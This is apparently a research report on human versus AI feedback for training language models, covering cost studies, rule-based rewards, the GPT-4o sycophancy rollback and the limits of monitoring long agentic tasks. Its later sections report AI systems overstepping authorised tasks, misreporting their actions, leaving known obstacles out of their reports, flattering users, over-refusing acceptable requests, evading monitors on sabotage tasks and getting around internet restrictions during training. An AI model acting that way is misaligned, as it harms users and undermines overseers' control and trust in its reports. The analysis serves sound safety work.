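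Agreement with human judgements is also an imperfect guide to the quality of the finished policy, so developers have to test the policy itself to know whether AI labels worked. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted new human choices 74 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the one trained on human labels, but the two policies were equally good. In another test, more detailed instructions made the judge's labels slightly more accurate and the resulting reward model slightly less accurate, and people preferred the resulting summaries 59 per cent of the time.

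Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at 2023 GPT-4 rates, about a tenth of the price of a human label. They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. In 60 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a reward model and the same judge. Because the judge scores the policy's latest replies, this method doesn't rely on comparisons that go out of date as the policy changes. If the developer's standards change, somebody still has to update the judge's instructions.

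### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

Human safety labels go out of date whenever a company revises its rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid paying for new ones. OpenAI's raters had also filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. Some favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help a user in another country.

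The researchers broke their rules into statements that are either true or false, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a given reply. The researchers added these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned from human comparisons about helpfulness:

total reward = r(output) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

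Each φ is one of the grader's estimates or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, the four might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply containing the forbidden material. They adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They labelled only 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

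| Training data | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

These results come from human evaluations by members of the research team. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns and weights them equally, which a safety team may not want. Human labels produced the safest model, but rule-based rewards produced one that refused far fewer acceptable requests. In a weighted sum of the two failure rates, the human-labelled model does better if an unsafe reply counts as more than about 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from the public, OpenAI's own moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard 2 both flagged about four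 times as many unsafe replies from the rule-based model as from the human-labelled one.

The make-up of the human data caused much of the over-refusal. The first model trained on it refused every acceptable request in the test. Raters had included a refusal among the bad replies for only a third of acceptable requests, so refusals appeared in the reward model's training data mostly as good answers. The safety data caused this problem despite making up only 1 per cent of that training set. Mu and colleagues inserted refusals by hand and retrained, and the table shows the corrected model. With rule-based rewards, they could penalise a bad refusal as soon as the policy produced one.

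The method needs a capable grader and rules that a model can check. The largest grader averaged 94 per cent accuracy on the true-or-false statements, but the next largest averaged 75 per cent. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with judgements that are hard to break into rules, such as how good an essay is. Advice that sounds sensible but is subtly wrong poses a similar problem, because a rule against bad advice only helps if the grader can recognise such advice as bad.

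### The budget-matched study of 2026

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on an equal budget, rather than with an equal number of comparisons as Lee and colleagues had done. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpfulness and summarisation.

To make the synthetic data, a small Llama model wrote messages in the voice of a randomly assigned persona, then wrote two candidate replies or summaries. A larger Qwen model compared the two 32 times, in random order, and the majority choice became the label. These comparisons cost $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. Using one comparison instead of 32 would have cut the cost from about 1 cent per example to a twentieth of a cent, but might have made the labels worse.

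The researchers estimated that human examples cost $1.30 each, based on Anthropic's red-teaming costs. They trained each model to imitate the preferred replies and then applied DPO. For 2,048 prompts, a third model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's replies with reference replies from existing datasets. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

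| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a synthetic example | 1.0 cent | 1.9 cents |
| Synthetic examples for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| Human examples for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Human data at $13,000 (10,000 examples) | Beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not Olmo | Stayed below the best synthetic result for all three |

With synthetic data, $200 to $400 was enough to reach high win rates, which then levelled off. Adding more data sometimes made results worse. At the $1,000 level, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 per cent, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of the data limited the win rates, since one small model wrote every example and one model judged them all.

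Models trained on human data improved more slowly, but they kept improving as the amount of data grew. On helpfulness, models trained on up to 769 human examples performed about as well as they had before training. On summarisation, small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent with 230 examples, then rose to 52 per cent with 10,000. Another 2,000 examples added only one percentage point.

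The researchers also spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. For nearly every model and task, the mixture did worse than the better source alone. With Llama on summarisation, the mixtures won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, against 59 per cent for human data and 72 per cent for synthetic data. These results don't rule out better ways of combining the two, because synthetic examples were so cheap that they outnumbered human ones in nearly every mixture.

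Training on one human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, made all three models worse. Instead of using hired raters, the dataset treats a Reddit comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment. Jokes can earn high scores, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. Restricting the topics and keeping only large score differences did not solve the problem. The study's main text places Anthropic's conversations between this dataset and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, but an appendix lists them as used only for evaluation.

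### How far the budget result reaches

The experiment compared human and synthetic datasets that differed in more than their labels. The human summarisation data consists largely of people's judgements of summaries written by OpenAI's 2020 models, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Each trained model began by imitating the preferred text, so some of the synthetic data's advantage probably came from better writing. Having people and a model label the same new pairs would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the writing.

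The evaluator was also a model. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time, and with the evaluator 72 and 76 per cent. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.21), so their labels were a poor standard for checking the evaluator. The evaluator's instructions for summaries put heavy weight on brevity. Models trained on synthetic summaries averaged 92 tokens per summary, against 213 for those trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues argue that length is unlikely to explain the overall results, since shorter replies won, but these instructions may have led the evaluator to favour short summaries.

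None of the tests measured harmlessness, and a small model writing as a random persona would rarely produce an attack. The study therefore supports using AI labels to judge quality on everyday requests, but provides little evidence about dangerous ones.

Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the price of human data from $1.00 to $1.60 per example. A much lower price would change the helpfulness result for Llama and Qwen. If it takes all 10,000 human examples to match the results from $400 of synthetic data, the break-even price is 4 cents per example. At $20 an hour, 4 cents pays for about seven seconds of work, but an average HelpSteer3 example is about 800 words long and takes more than three minutes to read. However, the researchers tested no helpfulness dataset with between 769 and 10,000 human examples. If 2,000 were enough, the break-even price would be 20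 cents.

A lower price for human data would matter less on summarisation, because human data performed worse than synthetic data at every size tested. A developer who values model quality over cost might still choose human data for helpfulness, since its results had not clearly levelled off. A stronger generator or judge could also improve the best results achievable with synthetic data, and the models in this study are small by the standards of late 2026.

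### AI judgements of safety

Studies that directly compare AI and human judgements of safety give mixed results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model decided whether replies broke a specific rule. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two models with three people who rated the severity of failures in 80 samples. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, against 18 bilingual annotators in South Asian languages. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's judgements of harm in counselling replies with those of two experts.

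| Study | Measure | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final replies | Correlation | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| *IndicSafe* | Kappa | 0.64 | Not compared here |
| *MHSafeEval* | Kappa | 0.33 to 0.39 | Not compared here |

In the counselling experiment, the model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 per cent of replies and caught 92 to 95 per cent of those they called harmful. But most of the replies were harmful, and the figures together imply that the model recognised fewer than half of the harmless ones. A reward model trained on such labels would probably teach a policy to be too cautious.

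AI judges do best when the harm is obvious or the rule is specific. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and that different judges gave conflicting verdicts on the same input. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which judges of harmfulness performed close to chance when red-teaming produced unfamiliar kinds of text. Human judgements also cost the most for attacks of this kind.

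Breaking a question into parts helps both models and people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. When they asked people a single broad question, agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.18). They then asked whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. With these questions, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.43 to 0.49.

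The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same two questions as the human labellers. It labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while people labelled 5,000 for $416. Classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels. When one broad question replaced the two, that advantage disappeared, and the model marked 30 per cent of comments as hostile instead of 22 per cent. The researchers trained classifiers, not chatbots, and still relied on 1,200 comments labelled by several people to find out which classifier was better.

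### Objections to AI feedback

If an AI judge cannot detect a fault, the policy can learn to produce it without penalty. The problem is worse when the judge and the policy had similar training and miss the same faults. People share blind spots too, but a developer who relies on one judge repeats that judge's errors throughout the labels. Using judges from different developers should help when their errors differ. People can also review the cases on which the judges disagree, although this will miss any case on which every judge is wrong.

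Judges may also favour their own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. Anthropic avoided the problem by holding the text constant and changing only which model was said to have produced it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour by an AI system, such as misleading users. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that a record came from Claude rather than from another company's model.

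That bias is small, but the test measured only the effect of naming the author. During training, a judge might favour a familiar style even when no author is named. Banerjee and colleagues reduced the risk by using models from three different developers to write, label and evaluate. Other biases are easier to address. Judges sometimes prefer whichever reply comes first, so Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Judges also tend to prefer longer replies, which developers can partly correct by comparing replies of similar length.

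Another objection is that developers often use AI to evaluate models trained on AI judgements. A policy that has learned to exploit one judge's mistakes will also score well with a similar judge. Mu and colleagues used the same grader for training and automatic tests, so they also had experienced colleagues evaluate replies without knowing which model had written them. The people and the grader ranked the three models in the same order on the combined score, although the grader flagged unsafe content more often. Because Constitutional AI and Lee and colleagues' experiments also relied on human evaluators, the case for AI feedback does not rest entirely on AI judges, but the budget-matched result depends much more heavily on one.

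AI feedback also builds on human work that somebody has already paid for. Constitutional AI started from a model trained on human helpfulness comparisons and used 42,496 attacks written by people, along with 140,335 that a model wrote in imitation. OpenAI added its rule-based rewards to those from a reward model trained on human comparisons. A developer can pay for this human work once and reuse it many times, but old attacks and labels may not cover new dangers.

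Human labels may be most useful for finding and correcting an AI judge's errors. Pooling human and AI labels did not improve results for Lee and colleagues or Banerjee and colleagues. Mu and colleagues had more success by adding rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on human safety labels, which reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe 2026 research that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves that the combination recovers human preferences under certain conditions.

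A small human sample can reveal a large bias. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of people prefer A, but the judge picks it 55 per cent of the time. Collecting 100 independent human labels would put the human figure at 40 per cent, give or take about 5 points, which is usually enough to show that the judge favours A when most people do not. The check would cost $67 at Lee and colleagues' price, or $4,500 if each label took a specialist half an hour at $90 an hour. But the developer has to choose the right cases to check and repeat the check for each kind of harm where the judge might err differently.

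### Where developers still pay people

Leading laboratories still pay people for work that AI feedback could in principle replace. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it uses workers from data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also relies on a written constitution to train its models, so it evidently combines human preferences with written principles.

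OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, and used specialised models to write examples for safety and other purposes. It also hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. OpenAI drew difficult requests for its safety tests from real use and from human red-teamers, so people still supply some of the test cases even where AI writes much of the training data.

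Lee and colleagues recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's mistakes can seriously harm people. Because experts charge the most for labels, these are also the fields where developers have the strongest financial reason to use AI labels instead.

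## Evidence from released models and their users

Once a model is public, its users can do some of the work of paid raters. Many chatbots let people rate a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and some occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. These ratings cost the developer almost nothing and cover whatever people ask about. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them had rated one reply, OpenAI would have gathered 500,000 ratings a week, about twice the number of votes in the largest open dataset. Buying that many at 67 cents each would cost $335,000.

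A thumbs up applies to one reply and does not show whether the user would have liked another one better. Users also choose whether to rate, so the ratings can misrepresent what most users want. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a weak business plan, and on reflection 600 of them would value a candid reply and 400 a flattering one. If 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second rate the reply, 12 ratings favour candour and 24 favour flattery. Most ratings probably also come before the user has acted on the advice. Someone who likes being told to quit their job may regret it months later, but is unlikely to change the rating.

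### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the next year to change its personality and make it more helpful. The last update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

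OpenAI trained its updates on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

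Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. This could happen even if no single change was large. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.3. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher.

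OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before release, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Experienced model designers also talked to each new version. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and others said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts.

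User feedback therefore failed both in training and in the decision to release the model. OpenAI trained the model partly on this feedback, then released it partly because of good results in A/B tests, which measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on these tests because they also measure approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

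OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether its use of thumbs ratings was new. On 29 April, OpenAI described the ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models. Three days later, it called the reward signal based on these ratings an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to mean that the company had never before used thumbs ratings as an additional reward, and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly.

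The episode is the best public evidence that cheap feedback can damage a released model. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery the signal caused. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

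### Flattery and preference data

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for flattery in comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 conversations, Meta's Community Alignment dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' replies. They used a Gemini model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit support, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since supporting a correct claim isn't flattery. On 299 test replies, the model's grades matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

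| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap, in points | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to ordinary user feedback, and its voters strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets contain different questions and replies, so the gap cannot be attributed to the voters alone. Smitha Milli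 of Meta worked on both this study and Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results.

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that if raters tend to reward agreement, the reward model can learn to reward it in general, and the policy then agrees with false claims too. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable reply won 35.5 times for every 24.9 times it lost, which is a score gap of 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model applied this bonus to every agreeable reply, and the starting model endorsed false claims 20 per cent of the time, the best policy with the penalty weight τ at 0.25 would endorse them 51 per cent of the time. With the smaller gap in Community Alignment, the figure would rise only to 27 per cent.

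These calculations probably overstate the effect, because people often prefer agreeable replies for other reasons, such as correctness, and a good reward model would partly separate agreement from those reasons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes, as a remedy, using the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those no more sycophantic than the starting model.

That remedy would leave in place any sycophancy the starting model already had. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, some saved before post-training and some after. In one test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. In the other, they objected after the model answered, saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

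Yao and colleagues distinguished how much a claim influenced a model from how confident the model already was in its answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.10, the right answer leads by 2.1 on a natural-log scale. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, it leads by 4.6. A claim that cuts the lead by 3 changes the model's answer in the first case but not in the second, although its influence is the same in both cases. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore be more confident rather than less suggestible.

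Even before post-training, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when an objection came after they had answered, the models without post-training mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned them more often. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones.

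Training on comparisons is not necessary for this behaviour, though it may strengthen it. Two of the model families included versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and before training on comparisons, and those versions also gave way. The example answers used in fine-tuning may have come from models trained on human preferences, so preference data could still have contributed indirectly.

Flattery can increase after training has ended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from 953 invented users, written to invite sycophancy. Putting a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They also trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played those values down.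 The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A flattering reply from a chatbot with memory could come from human ratings, an AI judge's instructions, the stored profile or a mixture.

### What the laboratories disclose

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include few details about the people who help train those models. Anthropic uses the same words to describe crowdworkers' role in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and neither passage gives the number of workers or their pay. In another document, Anthropic says that human trainers review Claude's responses during training to reinforce better and safer responses.

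According to the cards, Anthropic used only automated tests of biological risk for Opus 5. It skipped expert red-teaming and other "resource-intensive" tests with human participants because the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. It did use human testers for the more capable Mythos 5.1. Saving scarce specialists for the strongest models makes sense. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to make biology mistakes "that require significant expertise to catch", so ordinary raters would be poor judges of its biology work.

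The training section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card does not mention human raters. OpenAI's European disclosure lists user data, which is subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs and includes no interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself. Any ratings in that data were therefore of other models' replies, which would make them less useful than new comparisons of GPT-6 Astra's own replies.

Since 25 September 2025, Anthropic may train on Claude conversations unless the user opts out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Previously, users had to opt in. Under terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Anthropic can still train on material that a user gives feedback about, even if the user has opted out. Conversations from people who opt out therefore reach the training data mainly when they rate a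 reply or a safety system flags it, so this part of the data is especially unrepresentative.

User conversations may be more useful as a source of prompts than of ratings. OpenAI began using them in its safety tests after its models neared the maximum score on older tests. Users provide realistic dangerous requests for free, and OpenAI judges the replies by its safety policies instead of by whether users liked them. This avoids much of the cost of writing adversarial prompts, but it finds only dangers that have already come up in users' conversations.

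### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

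NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Persistence and overstepping may be connected, since a model that has learned to keep going may do so even when it should stop and ask.

None of these news reports links the failure to preference data or to any other part of training. Human comparisons could have contributed if raters saw only the final message and preferred a confident account of finished work. An automatic reward for completing tasks could also produce the same behaviour, as could training data with too few situations where the right choice was to stop. The published test results fit all three explanations.

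OpenAI could learn more by retraining the model with one reward changed, or by searching the training records for cases where overstepping earned a high score. Anthropic's September card includes a review of training data that covers reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments.

The decision also shows that a developer can catch some failures before release. In 2025 the only evidence against OpenAI's good results was a few testers' impressions, but in 2026 it had measured the fault itself. The next models had a fault similar to one of GPT-6.1's, though the cause may be different. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work.

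### Judging hours of autonomous work

Raters would have trouble finding GPT-6.1's faults by comparing final answers. They would have to check what the model did against what it was allowed to do and what it later reported. Office work is also hard to judge from the final result alone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes tasks such as building a valuation workbook from figures scattered across several files. A polished workbook can contain a wrong figure that a reviewer will notice only by checking the files.

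OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated timings for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A specialist comparing two attempts may therefore have about 80 minutes of activity to review. At $90 an hour, watching all of it would cost about $120 per comparison, or $1.2 million for 10,000 comparisons.

That is how long the model takes to run, and people can read a log faster than a model produces it. A specialist who needed only a tenth of that time would cost $12 per comparison, but someone who skims may miss one unauthorised action among hundreds of harmless ones. Even the raters who compared long research reports judged only the finished text, not the actions behind it.

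The rater's choice still carries at most one bit of information, however many hours of work it covers, and does not identify the step that went wrong. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions to finish the job in one attempt and stops to ask in the other. A vote for the second attempt does not show whether the rater valued its caution or found a mistake in the first. Asking raters to mark individual actions would help, but takes longer.

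Long tasks take much less human work to judge when a computer can check the result. In a biology test that Anthropic used for Opus 5, people and models predicted how RNA sequences would perform and then designed better ones. The 57 human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours each, but nobody had to read their work to score it, because a computer could compare their predictions with known values. There is no similar check for whether a model should have asked permission.

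Developers can have AI monitors search for suspicious behaviour and send people only the worst cases. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If people spent half an hour reviewing each task, the work would take about 27,000 hours and cost about $2.4 million at $90 an hour.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases will miss any fault the monitor fails to flag. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better in some tests. People can also be slow to act on an alert. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 another OpenAI model, still in training, got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for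 about two and a half more hours.
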